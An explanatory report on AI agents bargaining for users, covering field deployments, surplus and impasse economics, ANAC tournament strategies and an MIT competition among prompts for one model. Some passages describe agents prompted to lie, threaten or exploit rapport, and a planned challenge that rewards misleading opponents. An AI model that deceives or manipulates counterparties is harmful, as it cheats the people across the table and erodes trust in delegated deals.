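# What happens when many AI agents bargain with one another on behalf of users

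## How bargaining through AI agents works and how its results are measured

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or firm, such as reading messages, searching websites, filling in forms and, increasingly, bargaining. Bargaining through an AI agent resembles bargaining through a lawyer or an estate agent. The person or firm explains what they want and the worst terms they would accept, and the agent negotiates with the other side. Economists call the person or firm the agent represents the principal.

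The other side may also use an AI agent, and both agents may run on the same model, the large trained system that produces their words and decisions. A popular model's bad habits appear in every deal its agents make, so they affect many more people than one human negotiator's would. The most important results are therefore the total value created by all the deals in a market and how much of it each side gets.

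### From brief to deal

A delegated negotiation starts with a brief, in which the principal tells the agent what to buy or sell, what matters and where to stop. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, write that a brief can miss part of what the principal wants because the principal may be unable to spell everything out or the agent may misread the instructions. They expect better models to reduce the misreading, but people may still be unable to put everything they want into words. For example, someone selling a house mostly has to explain how to trade price against speed, while a buyer may care about natural light or a nearby park without ever having said so.

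The brief also gives the agent private information, most importantly the principal's reservation value, which is the worst deal the principal would accept rather than have no deal. For example, a seller might accept no less than $40 for a used bicycle. The seller's agent needs that number to know when to walk away, but it must hide it from the buyer, who could otherwise offer $40 and refuse to go higher.

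The agents then take turns making offers. At each turn, the software gives the model its brief and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message, usually a price with an argument for it. For example, the seller's agent might ask for $80, and the buyer's agent, whose user would pay up to $70, might offer $45. They might then move to $68 and $52, then to $62 and $57, and agree on $60. Either agent can also walk away. Many experiments limit the number of rounds, and talks that reach the limit without an agreement or a refusal end in deadlock.

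In full delegation, the agent makes and accepts offers without asking the user about each step. In a weaker form, the agent negotiates, but a human decides whether to accept the final deal.

### Where agents already bargain

Large companies were the first to bargain through AI agents. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough human buyers to bargain with these small suppliers would have cost more than it brought in, so Walmart used a chatbot. The trade conference ProcureCon Supply Chain quotes the pilot's results from *Harvard Business Review*: the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 100 invited suppliers, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained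 an average of 35 more days to pay.

*AI powers procurement at Walmart*, from the supply-chain association ASCM, reports that Walmart later reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved an average of 3%, with 2,000 negotiations running at once. The 68% figure dates from 2022, so it reflects much older software than the agents of 2026.

Companies differ in how much autonomy they give the software. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Vodafone as another corporation that uses AI for supplier deals at scale. Many of these buyers use negotiation software from the same vendor, Pactum, which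 lists more than 50 large enterprises as customers, including Walmart and Honeywell.

Consumers got comparable tools in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent that can negotiate for its user, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. The agent checks with the user before it makes a purchase. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reports that by October 21 more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. It is unknown how many of these purchases involved haggling.

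OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, also appeared in September, for subscribers paying $100 a month. OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan on December 2, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, which gives no user count. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are closer to shopping around than to bargaining. In one, a dot detects a higher internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it detects a drop in a television's price and requests a refund once the user approves. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

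In most of this bargaining, only one side uses an agent. Walmart's chatbot was built to negotiate with human suppliers, and a consumer's agent often has to use a website designed for people. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is developing a Personal Agent Protocol with Shopify, Walmart and others, a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because some businesses will not want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Until such systems are common, most evidence on bargaining between agents has to come from experiments.

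### Surplus, price and impasse

Surplus is the total gain from a deal. In a sale it equals the buyer's maximum price minus the seller's minimum price, so the bicycle sale has a surplus of $70 − $40 = $30. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*. These gains add up to $30 at any price, so haggling divides the surplus without changing its size. A price outside the $40 to $70 range leaves one side worse off than no deal would, as the buyer would be if their agent agreed to $75.

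Efficiency is the share of the available surplus that the parties realise, minus any losses from delay that a study counts. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though one would have benefited both sides. If a seller wants at least $70 and a buyer will pay at most $40, walking away is the right result and does not count as an impasse.

This makes field data hard to interpret. Walmart's pilot ended without agreement for 36 of 100 suppliers, but 36% may overstate the impasse rate, because some of those suppliers may have had no terms to offer that Walmart would have accepted. The savings figure covers only what Walmart gained and leaves out what the suppliers gained or gave up. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the reservation values themselves, so they know the surplus in every negotiation before it starts.

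Now suppose the bicycle sale takes place 1,000 times, with different people and the same two reservation values. The available surplus is $30,000.

| What the agents do | Deals | Buyers gain | Sellers gain | Surplus lost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settle at $55 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 10% end in impasse, the rest settle at $55 | 900 | $13,500 | $13,500 | $3,000 | 90% |
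| All settle at $65 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 10% end in impasse, the rest settle at $65 | 900 | $4,500 | $22,500 | $3,000 | 90% |

If 10% of negotiations end in impasse, $3,000 in gains from trade is lost, assuming those buyers and sellers don't find other trading partners. If agents always settle at $65 instead of $55, no gains are lost overall, but $10,000 moves from buyers to sellers. In a study that reported only efficiency, the $65 market would get a perfect score, even though its buyers gain two thirds less than they would at $55.

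A single negotiation isn't enough to estimate the average price or how often negotiations fail. A sale at $65 could come from a model whose deals always favour sellers, or from one buyer that conceded too easily in a market where the average price is $55. And if 10% of negotiations end in impasse, ten in a row will still all succeed about 35% of the time.

The number of different AI negotiators in the market also matters. If 1,000 buyers each used a different one, some would pay $45 and others $65, and the errors would partly cancel across the group. If they all used one model that favors sellers by $10, the errors would not cancel. People who sell as often as they buy would still come out roughly even over the years, but consumers who deal with retailers would not, because they are nearly always buyers.

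### When there is more than a price to settle

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other available outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. This is a weak test in single-issue bargaining, where only the price is negotiated. Every price from $40 to $70 is Pareto efficient, so the parties fail the test only if they don't reach a deal.

In multi-issue bargaining, unlike single-issue bargaining, the parties can reach a deal and still waste much of the surplus. Suppose a retailer and a supplier start from payment within 30 days and a one-year contract. Moving payment to 60 days would be worth $900 to the retailer and cost the supplier $300. Extending the contract to two years would be worth $1,000 to the supplier and cost the retailer $400.

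Negotiators who split each issue down the middle would agree on 45 days and 18 months. If gains and costs scale proportionally, the retailer would gain $250 and the supplier $350. If each side instead gave way on the issue that mattered less to it, they would agree on 60 days and two years, and the retailer would gain $500 and the supplier $700, each twice as much as from splitting the difference. Negotiation researchers call this creating value and distinguish it from claiming value, as the bicycle seller does by pushing the price up.

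Neither side knows how much the other values each issue. To find the trade, an agent has to reveal something about its priorities, and its opponent may use that information to claim more. A low impasse rate is weak evidence of good bargaining over several issues, because agents that split everything evenly would almost always agree but would still leave half of this surplus unrealised.

### Why some failure is unavoidable

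A theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983 shows why an impasse may not be the agents' fault.

In this setting, one seller bargains with one buyer over a single indivisible item. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within continuous ranges that overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a worthwhile trade exists. Both parties care only about their own expected gain and will misstate their value to increase it. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a trade every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does, if both sides join voluntarily and no outsider subsidises it.

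The bicycle sale helps explain why. A buyer who would pay up to $70 has a reason to claim a lower maximum, since that may bring the price down, and the seller has a reason to claim a higher minimum. Sometimes both exaggerate and miss a deal that would have benefited them. A procedure could remove the temptation by making each side's price independent of its own claim. The buyer would pay the seller's minimum, $40, and the seller would receive the buyer's maximum, $70. Neither would lose anything by being honest, but someone else would have to supply the $30 difference.

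Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the best an unsubsidised procedure can do when the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best procedure, trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. A buyer at $70 would trade with a seller at $40 but not with one at $50. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties still realise about 84% (27/32) of the possible surplus.

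Making the agents more intelligent doesn't raise that ceiling, because it comes from what each side knows and wants. An experiment with private values should be judged against the ceiling, so 90% efficiency could be impressive in one design and poor in another. The theorem doesn't apply when the ranges of sellers' minimums and buyers' maximums don't overlap and sellers' minimums are always lower, so any impasse in that case is the negotiators' fault. For example, if everyone knows that sellers' minimums are below $50 and buyers' maximums are above $60, a fixed price of $55 would close every sale.

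Honest agents could in principle also avoid the theorem's result. If both sides disclosed their true limits, they could settle on the midpoint and never miss a worthwhile deal. This arrangement is fragile because a principal would do better against honest agents by telling their own agent to understate its limit.

### Model, instructions and goals

When a market is described as full of near-identical negotiators, the agents may be alike in their model, their instructions or their users' goals.

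The model supplies the agent's general abilities and habits. Every Muse agent runs on one model, Muse Spark, so the agents of Meta's 10 million users share these traits. Dots are less uniform. Forlini describes a system that sends different tasks to different OpenAI models. Instructions cover how to bargain, such as how high to open, how fast to concede and whether to be friendly. They may come from the user, the company that built the product, or a template that thousands of people have copied. Goals are what the principal wants from the deal, including the reservation value. Two people selling the same car through the same agent have different goals if one needs the money by Friday and the other can wait until spring.

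How to fix a bad outcome depends on its cause. If agents fail in the same way because they share instructions, users can write different ones. If the cause is the model, new instructions may or may not help, and only experiments can show how much. Shared goals can cause trouble even without AI. If 1,000 people want the same apartment, they will bid up the rent no matter who negotiates for them.

In practice, the layers are hard to separate. Shahidi and colleagues note that models fill gaps in an incomplete brief with assumptions learned from their training data. If two users of the same model leave out the same detail, the model is likely to fill it in the same way for both, and their agents will seem to represent similar users because they share a model. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that widespread AI assistance makes negotiation messages more alike.

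Researchers call a negotiation self-play when the same model or strategy runs both sides. A homogeneous population is a market in which most agents share one model or strategy, even if their instructions differ. In both cases, the users can still have opposing interests. If one Muse user sold a bicycle to another and both left the haggling to their agents, the same model would negotiate for a high price on the seller's behalf and a low one on the buyer's.

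## Programmed negotiators in tournaments

Researchers were testing negotiating software long before language models could negotiate. Since 2010, much of this work has taken place in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), in which teams submit programs that bargain with one another. The competition had 7 participants in its first edition and more than 850 across all editions up to 2025, according to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026). The organisers publish every agent's code, so anyone can run an agent against a copy of itself to see how a market full of that agent would fare.

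### How a tournament works

In the main league, the agents usually bargain in pairs by alternating offers, without accompanying messages. Each offer is a complete deal, usually covering several issues. Each agent has a private utility function, which gives every possible deal a score from 0 to 1. In most editions, the score is a weighted sum over the issues.

The retailer and supplier in the earlier example were bargaining over payment and contract length. The two issues were worth $900 and $400 to the retailer, so in its utility function payment has a weight of 900/1,300, or 0.69, and contract length 0.31. In the supplier's, payment has a weight of 0.23 and contract length 0.77. If they agree on payment in 60 days and a two-year contract, the retailer scores 0.69 and the supplier 0.77. If they meet halfway on both issues, each scores 0.5.

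Every negotiation has a deadline, which was three minutes in 2011 and 60 seconds in 2022. An agent that runs out of time gets its reservation value, which was zero in 2022. Some scenarios also penalise delay. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) gives the 2011 formula, in which a deal reached at time *t* with utility *U* is worth *U* × *d*^*t*. Here *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and *d* is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

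In a round-robin tournament, each agent negotiates with every other agent in many scenarios, then again with the roles swapped. Organisers usually rank agents by individual utility, the average score an agent gets for itself. In 2022 they also gave a prize for social welfare, the sum of both sides' scores.

An agent can do well on social welfare and badly on individual utility. In *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) reran the 2022 competition with 19 agents and 427,500 negotiations. One agent, AgentFish, reached a deal 99.7% of the time and had the second-highest social welfare. But its average individual utility was 0.59, which ranked 16th, while its opponents averaged 0.91.

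### Why holding out pays and what it costs

Many agents follow a concession rule that depends only on the clock. In its simplest form, the rule is:

target utility = 1 − *t*^(1/*e*)

At time *t*, the agent proposes deals worth about its current target to its own side and accepts anything at least as good. The number *e* controls how early it lowers that target. Halfway to the deadline, an agent with *e* = 1 has lowered its target to 0.5, while an agent with *e* = 0.2 still has a target of 0.97. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020) build this target curve into a more complex agent. They call an agent with *e* above 1 a conceder and one with *e* below 1 a Boulware agent, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to change it.

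Suppose two copies of one agent split a pie of size 1. Each demands 1 − *t*^(1/*e*) and so offers the other *t*^(1/*e*). They agree once the offer equals the demand, which happens when *t*^(1/*e*) = 1/2, or *t* = (1/2)^*e*. With *e* = 1 they agree at *t* = 0.5, and with *e* = 0.2 at about *t* = 0.87.

Both pairs split the pie equally. But if the pie loses half its value over the full period, each agent in the first pair gets 0.5 × 0.5^0.5, or about 0.35, and each agent in the second gets 0.5 × 0.5^0.87, or about 0.27. Efficiency is 71% for the first pair and 55% for the second.

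A user choosing alone would still pick the agent that concedes later. When an agent with *e* = 0.2 meets one with *e* = 1, they agree at about *t* = 0.75, and the more patient agent gets three quarters of the remaining pie.

| Your agent | Your score if the other agent has *e* = 1 | Your score if the other agent has *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| *e* = 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

An agent with *e* = 0.2 scores higher whichever agent the other side uses. If everyone therefore chooses it, everyone gets 0.27, but they would get 0.35 if they all chose the other agent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The harm depends on how much value the pie loses through delay. If it kept its full value until the deadline, everyone would get 0.5 whichever agent they all used.

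Real entrants hold out even longer. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that came second on individual utility in the official 2022 competition. By default it uses *e* = 0.1 and a minimum target of 0.5, so it still asks for about 0.95 after 80% of the time has passed. It also estimates how late an opponent started to concede, and concedes just as late the next time they meet.

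Shymanski's reason for this matching is that an agent gets exploited if it concedes earlier than its opponent. In the pie example, an agent with *e* = 1 that matched an opponent with *e* = 0.2 would raise its own score from 0.15 to 0.27. But their combined score would fall from 0.59 to 0.55, because both would now concede slowly.

### MiCRO

An agent that follows the clock concedes no matter what the other side does, so waiting works against it. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, introduced an agent that concedes only when its opponent does. Its name, MiCRO, stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". It works as follows:

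1. Before the talks, it ranks every possible deal from best to worst for its own side.
2. On its turn, it counts how many different deals each side has proposed. If it has not proposed more than its opponent, it proposes the next deal on its list.
3. If it has proposed more, it repeats one of its earlier proposals, picked at random.
4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. It never proposes or accepts anything below its reservation value.

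MiCRO treats any new offer from its opponent as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO's side than the last, because it cannot tell what the opponent gave up by making it. It does not estimate the opponent's preferences, and for its own side it needs only a ranking of possible offers, not exact scores.

Suppose two copies of MiCRO represent the retailer and the supplier, and each issue has only two options. The retailer's favourite deal is 60 days and one year (a gain of $900), followed by 60 days and two years ($500). The supplier's favourite is 30 days and two years ($1,000), followed by 60 days and two years ($700). Each agent first proposes its side's favourite deal. The retailer's agent then proposes 60 days and two years, and the supplier's agent accepts because it would have proposed the same deal next. The agents find the best trade in three offers without disclosing what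 either issue is worth to their side.

If the supplier's agent had kept repeating its first offer, the retailer's agent would have stayed at its own second offer. The supplier would have gained nothing by waiting, whereas an agent that concedes as time passes would have kept conceding.

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top agents of four past competitions. Against the top three of 2018, it had the highest average score, 0.667, including negotiations with copies of itself. Two copies of MiCRO scored 0.745 each, compared with 0.708 for two of the runner-up, Beta One, and 0.54 for two of Meng Wan. MiCRO tied for first against the 2019 agents, and came first or tied for first against those of 2012 and 2013. It concedes in the smallest possible steps, but even in the largest scenario, with 390,625 possible deals, two copies always agreed within 80 seconds, out of 180 allowed.

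De Jonge concluded that the test scenarios are too simple. Two copies of MiCRO move down their lists in step, so they meet after going through the same number of deals. The result is balanced only if each side has about the same number of deals it likes at least as much as the balanced one. In a lopsided negotiation, a party with a few good options would lose a lot at each step, while a party with hundreds of nearly equivalent options would lose almost nothing.

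Most of the competition's scenarios are symmetrical. In 29 of 35 scenarios from 2012 and 2013, the scores that two copies of MiCRO could count on were within 0.1 of the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for this symmetry. The organisers generated the 2022 scenarios at random, and these were less symmetrical, but Renting found that two copies of MiCRO would still reach exactly the deal with the highest social welfare in about a third of them. It is an open question how symmetrical real negotiations are.

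This weakens the evidence against opponent modelling, which De Jonge still considers essential to automated negotiation. De Jonge proposes MiCRO as a benchmark for other agents and advises against treating it as a practical strategy.

Identical agents can also deadlock. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extended MiCRO to talks among three parties, all of whom have to accept a deal. In an early design, each agent waited until both of the others had made as many different proposals as it had. If the agent that was behind accepted an old offer from the second agent and the third rejected it, the acceptance did not count as a new proposal. The second and third agents therefore went on repeating old offers, and the first went on accepting them. An agent that conceded as time passed would probably have broken the deadlock, but three agents using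 the same rule could wait for one another until the deadline. The paper fixed this by counting an acceptance as a concession.

### Which agents survive when users can switch

A tournament average gives equal weight to every opponent, but in a real market users would abandon the weak agents, and a popular agent would often face copies of itself. Researchers account for this with empirical game-theoretic analysis. They run every agent against every other agent and against itself, tabulate the average scores, and check whether any user could do better by switching to another agent in the table. A combination of agents is an empirical Nash equilibrium if no user would gain by switching alone.

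Baarslag and colleagues did this for the eight finalists of 2011. The winner, HardHeaded, scored 0.91 against a softer agent, IAMhaggler2011, but only 0.58 against a copy of itself. Another finalist, Gahboninho, scored 0.71 against a copy of itself. Against the seven other finalists, HardHeaded averaged about 0.75 and Gahboninho about 0.74. On these figures, HardHeaded is the better choice only while copies of it make up less than about 6% of its opponents. Above that, it would score less than Gahboninho would against the same share of its own copies.

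The researchers then considered tournaments of eight players, each free to switch among the top three agents. Two line-ups were stable: eight copies of Gahboninho, or six of HardHeaded and two of IAMhaggler2011. A series of profitable switches led to the all-Gahboninho line-up from 92% of the possible starting line-ups. Eight copies of HardHeaded were not stable, because one player could raise its score from 0.58 to 0.61 by switching to the softer agent.

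The researchers found no pure equilibrium in single negotiations between two players who could each use any of the eight finalists. Players switching to more profitable agents would cycle through pairings of Gahboninho, Agent K and Nice Tit-for-Tat, without HardHeaded.

Renting repeated the exercise with the 19 agents from 2022. Their scores against copies of themselves ranged from 0.219 to 0.820, a much wider spread than in the tournament.

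| Agent | Tournament rank | Average score | Talks ending in a deal | Score against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 0.739 | 89% | 0.809 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 0.721 | 81% | 0.767 |
| MiCRO | 10 | 0.640 | 71% | 0.820 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 11 | 0.630 | 66% | 0.377 |
| AgentFish | 16 | 0.590 | 99.7% | 0.772 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 0.551 | 57% | 0.219 |

MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent performed almost equally well in the tournament, but users would get more than twice as much in a market where every agent was MiCRO as in one where every agent was ProcrastinAgent. ProcrastinAgent earned much of its average score against opponents that concede easily, such as AgentFish, and it would not meet such opponents in a market of its own copies. When the two played each other, ProcrastinAgent scored 1.00 and AgentFish scored 0.39. AgentFish does well against its own copies, but other agents can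 easily exploit it.

Across all the agents, 18.4% of the negotiations ended without a deal, which scored zero. The rate rose from 7% in the third of scenarios where the two sides' interests were most compatible to 32% in the third where they were most opposed. Renting blames competitive strategies, which raised an agent's own average score even though they caused more failures.

Two single-agent markets were stable, one where everyone used MiCRO and one where everyone used SuperAgent. Everyone would score higher in the MiCRO market, at 0.820 instead of 0.767. But a user who switched to MiCRO while everyone else stayed with SuperAgent would drop to 0.657, so a market could remain with SuperAgent unless many users switched together. A market where everyone used ChargingBoul, the tournament's top agent, was narrowly unstable, because a user there would score 0.822 by switching to MiCRO and 0.809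 by staying with ChargingBoul.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found a similar pattern with three parties. Three copies of MiCRO scored 0.837 each, and three copies of PonPoko, the 2017 winner, scored 0.746 each. Both were equilibria, but the PonPoko one is doubtful because a player who switched to MiCRO would score 0.744, and the 0.002 difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

In an empirical equilibrium, no single user can gain by switching to another agent in the table, but somebody might write a better agent. Renting and colleagues used software to tune an agent's settings on 20 opponents and 56 scenarios, and in a later tournament the tuned agent beat the next-best agent by 5.1%. Without the tuned agent, the gap between first and second place had been about 0.01%.

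The method also assumes that users know the scores and act on them, and it can't predict which of several equilibria a market will reach. A weakness of tournament rankings is that they depend on which agents compete. When Renting calculated the results for every possible group of two or more of the 19 agents, each agent came first in some of the 524,268 groups.

### The 2025 competition

The 2025 edition moved further from isolated deals. Aydoğan and colleagues report that 42 teams took part across two leagues. In the main league, an agent negotiated with several opponents one after another, and its score depended on the combination of deals. For example, a job hunter would keep only the best offer, while a buyer who needed ten units would lose value by buying more or fewer.

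Two agents tied for first place. One, RUFL, estimated the value of a deal by searching through a tree of possible later deals. The other, SAC Agent, ignored later deals and used a time-based concession rule, with its speed set by a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). SAC Agent tied even though ignoring later deals should have been a handicap. But looking ahead required a lot of computation because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and many entrants ran into memory problems.

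The supply chain league is closer to the procurement deals that Walmart and others have automated. Each agent runs a factory in a simulated market and tries to maximise its profit. It negotiates with several suppliers or customers at once over price and quantity, and pays a penalty if it fails to meet its commitments. In the OneShot track, products perish each day and an agent either buys or sells. In the Standard track, an agent does both, can store goods at a cost, and negotiates delivery dates too.

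For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied mainly on rules of thumb suited to the game and did little complex opponent modelling. The Standard winner, AS0, set its minimum prices from expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that each contract should add to its profit. In the OneShot track, three new agents shared first place. CostAverseAgent prioritized avoiding losses over making a profit. AlmostEqualAgent tried to share the surplus proportionally and agree quickly. Rchan was more elaborate, adjusting its targets and estimating market conditions.

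Aydoğan and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness and cost control often beat complex opponent modelling in volatile markets with many simultaneous negotiations. That seems plausible, since an agent with several open negotiations can hurt itself by committing to too much, however well it models each partner. But the OneShot scores are weak evidence for any one design, because the three winners scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896, and the previous year's winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, scored higher, at 1.0915.

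Progress also seems to have slowed. From 2020 on, every finalist in the supply chain league had been able to beat the previous year's winner. In 2025, the previous OneShot winner was still the top performer, and only AS0 beat the previous Standard winner. The rules had not changed since 2024, and entrants could build on earlier agents' published code.

### What carries over to language models

A language model has no *e* that a researcher can look up. How fast it concedes depends on its training, its instructions and what the other side writes, so the same model may concede quickly in one negotiation and hold firm in the next. Researchers can estimate an average concession curve by running many negotiations, but a new version of the model or reworded instructions could change the curve.

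The incentives in the pie example don't depend on how an agent produces its offers. If patient agents get more out of impatient ones, users have a reason to make their agents patient, and telling a language model to hold firm until the last round is as easy as setting *e* to 0.2. Experiments with language models, such as those on supply contracts, can test whether the model follows that instruction consistently and how much value two copies lose to delay.

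The method of testing agents against copies and then asking who would switch also applies to language models, but it requires much more testing because each set of instructions may act as a separate strategy. A tournament with 19 programs needs a table of 361 average scores, while one like the MIT competition, with hundreds of sets of instructions for one model, needs tens of thousands.

MiCRO itself is poorly suited to language models. In the 2022 rerun its negotiations averaged about 4,600 offers, and a language model may have only ten or twenty turns. In that time, an agent that moved down a list of 10,000 deals one place at a time would still be offering deals close to its favourites. A program could instead choose the offers while the model wrote only the accompanying messages. The tournament results would then be a better guide, although the program would need to move down the list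 in larger steps.

The biggest gap in the tournament evidence is conversation. A programmed agent can reveal something about its user only through its offers and their timing. A language model can also bluff, appeal to fairness, or give away its user's reservation value when the other side asks for it. For 2026, Aydoğan and colleagues expected to explore language models in a league where agents negotiate with humans. They also planned a challenge in which agents earn points both for the deals they reach and for misleading their opponents.

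## The MIT competition, with one model and hundreds of instructions

In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a tournament in which the agents all used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in their instructions. Entrants wrote these instructions, called prompts, in ordinary language, whereas ANAC entrants write their own programs. The setup resembles a market where everyone uses the same app but can tell it how to bargain.

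The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. It covers 180,098 negotiations between agents from 278 entrants. The first version, from March 2025, reported about 120,000 negotiations and 253 participants.

### How the competition worked

In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. Entrants then received feedback on their agents, and 197 people submitted a prompt for the final round. The final round had three parts: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each part, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 392 negotiations per agent.

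The same prompt had to work for buyers and sellers, landlords and tenants. Before each prompt, the organisers added an instruction to act as if the model knew nothing about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, this made the agents follow their prompts more closely. It probably also suppressed some of the habits that GPT-4o-mini would show in a real market, where it wouldn't be given this instruction.

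The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed, the joint value they created in the two contracts, the impression they made and the number of messages they needed. They call the last measure efficiency, but it does not measure the share of the surplus that the parties realise. The impression scores came from the opposing agents, which filled in a questionnaire designed for people. In a separate check on 228 cases, an AI's answers correlated with those of the human negotiators at 0.58, so AI answers are a rough substitute for human ones.

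### A third of the talks failed

The seller could sell the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one from a store for $120, so every negotiation had a surplus of $80. Agents reached a deal in 68% of negotiations and gained an average of $27.64 each, counting failed talks as zero. Each pair therefore captured about $55 on average, or 69% of the available surplus. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't explain the failures, because the $40 and $120 limits never changed and a fixed price of $80 would have closed every sale.

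The contracts went about as badly, with 31% of employment talks and 37% of rental talks ending without a deal.

Average results differed widely between agents, even though they all ran on one model. In the chair negotiation, the least successful agent closed 40% of its sales and the most successful closed 86%. Average gains ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. Instructions alone can therefore greatly affect what a user gets, at least with this model and against varied opponents.

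The differences in joint value seem to come from how often each agent reached a deal. The researchers attribute them to skill at finding trades between issues, but employment deals were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, and most fell within 90 points of that. A failed negotiation gave each side 500 points, or 1,000 together. An agent that closed 44% of its deals, the lowest rate in the field, should have created an average of 0.44 × 4,290 + 0.56 × 1,000 = 2,448 points. The lowest average in the field was 2,457. The same calculation for the highest deal rate, 84%, gives 3,764, and the highest average was 3,772.

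So the agents that created the most value were mainly the ones that reached deals most often. The joint value of a deal was nearly the same whichever agents made it. These figures don't show whether almost all of the agents found the good trades or almost all of them missed the same ones.

Some transcripts contain plain mistakes. One buyer's agent paid $126 for the chair, with a small cushion as a bonus, although its user could have bought a similar chair for $120. A seller's agent refused to go below $140 and told the buyer in the same message that its alternative was to sell for $40.

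### Warmth and dominance

The researchers used another model, GPT-4.5, to rate every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance. A warm prompt tells the agent to be friendly and show empathy for the other side. A dominant prompt tells it to be firm and push its own interests. An agent can be both warm and dominant. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

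They then estimated how each trait related to the results. The table shows, based on their estimates, the difference in results associated with 50 extra points of warmth.

| Negotiation | Own gain, all talks | Own gain, deals only | Opponent's gain, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | +$13.50 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) | +$4.50 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +149 points |
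| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | +325 points |

Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall, though they got slightly worse terms in the deals they made. In the chair negotiation, 50 extra points of warmth would raise the deal rate from 68% to roughly 78%.

The last column matters most for a whole population. In every negotiation, a warm agent was worth more to its opponent than to its own user. The opponent also benefits from the extra deals, and it gets better terms. A user who thinks only of their own gain will therefore undervalue warmth.

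Dominance had weaker effects. Among completed deals, scoring 50 points higher on dominance was associated with $4 more on the chair and 28 more points on the employment contract, but no clear gain on the table or the rental contract. When failed talks are included, only the chair result remains clear, at $3. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often. But dominance had no clear effect on deal rates in the final round, so coldness seems to have done more harm than dominance.

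An entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to lie and make threats, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was prompted to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get a better price. It scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and it did well both at reaching deals and at gaining value from them.

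Warmth and dominance together explain only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. The entrants also chose their own styles, so warm prompts may have been better in other ways. Warmth may also help less when one side has no good alternative to a deal. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says he expects a party in that position to keep negotiating even if the other side is rude.

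Among the 157 people whose agents the researchers tracked across both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the feedback, even though warm agents had earned more in the preliminary round. The researchers suspect that competitive pressure caused the shift. If ordinary users respond the same way, a market could become harsher without anyone profiting from it.

### The winner and the tricksters

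The overall winner, NegoMate, had a long prompt that made the agent prepare before it bargained. The agent had to rank its user's goals, judge what each issue was worth, guess the other side's priorities, and plan its opening, concessions and limit. It wrote out this reasoning, called chain of thought, in notes its opponent couldn't see. NegoMate came first for points earned in the contracts, second for the impression it made and third for joint value.

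In one chair sale, NegoMate set a floor of $100 in its notes, though its user could get only $40 elsewhere. The buyer opened at $80 and the two agents settled on $100, which gave NegoMate's user $60 of the $80 surplus.

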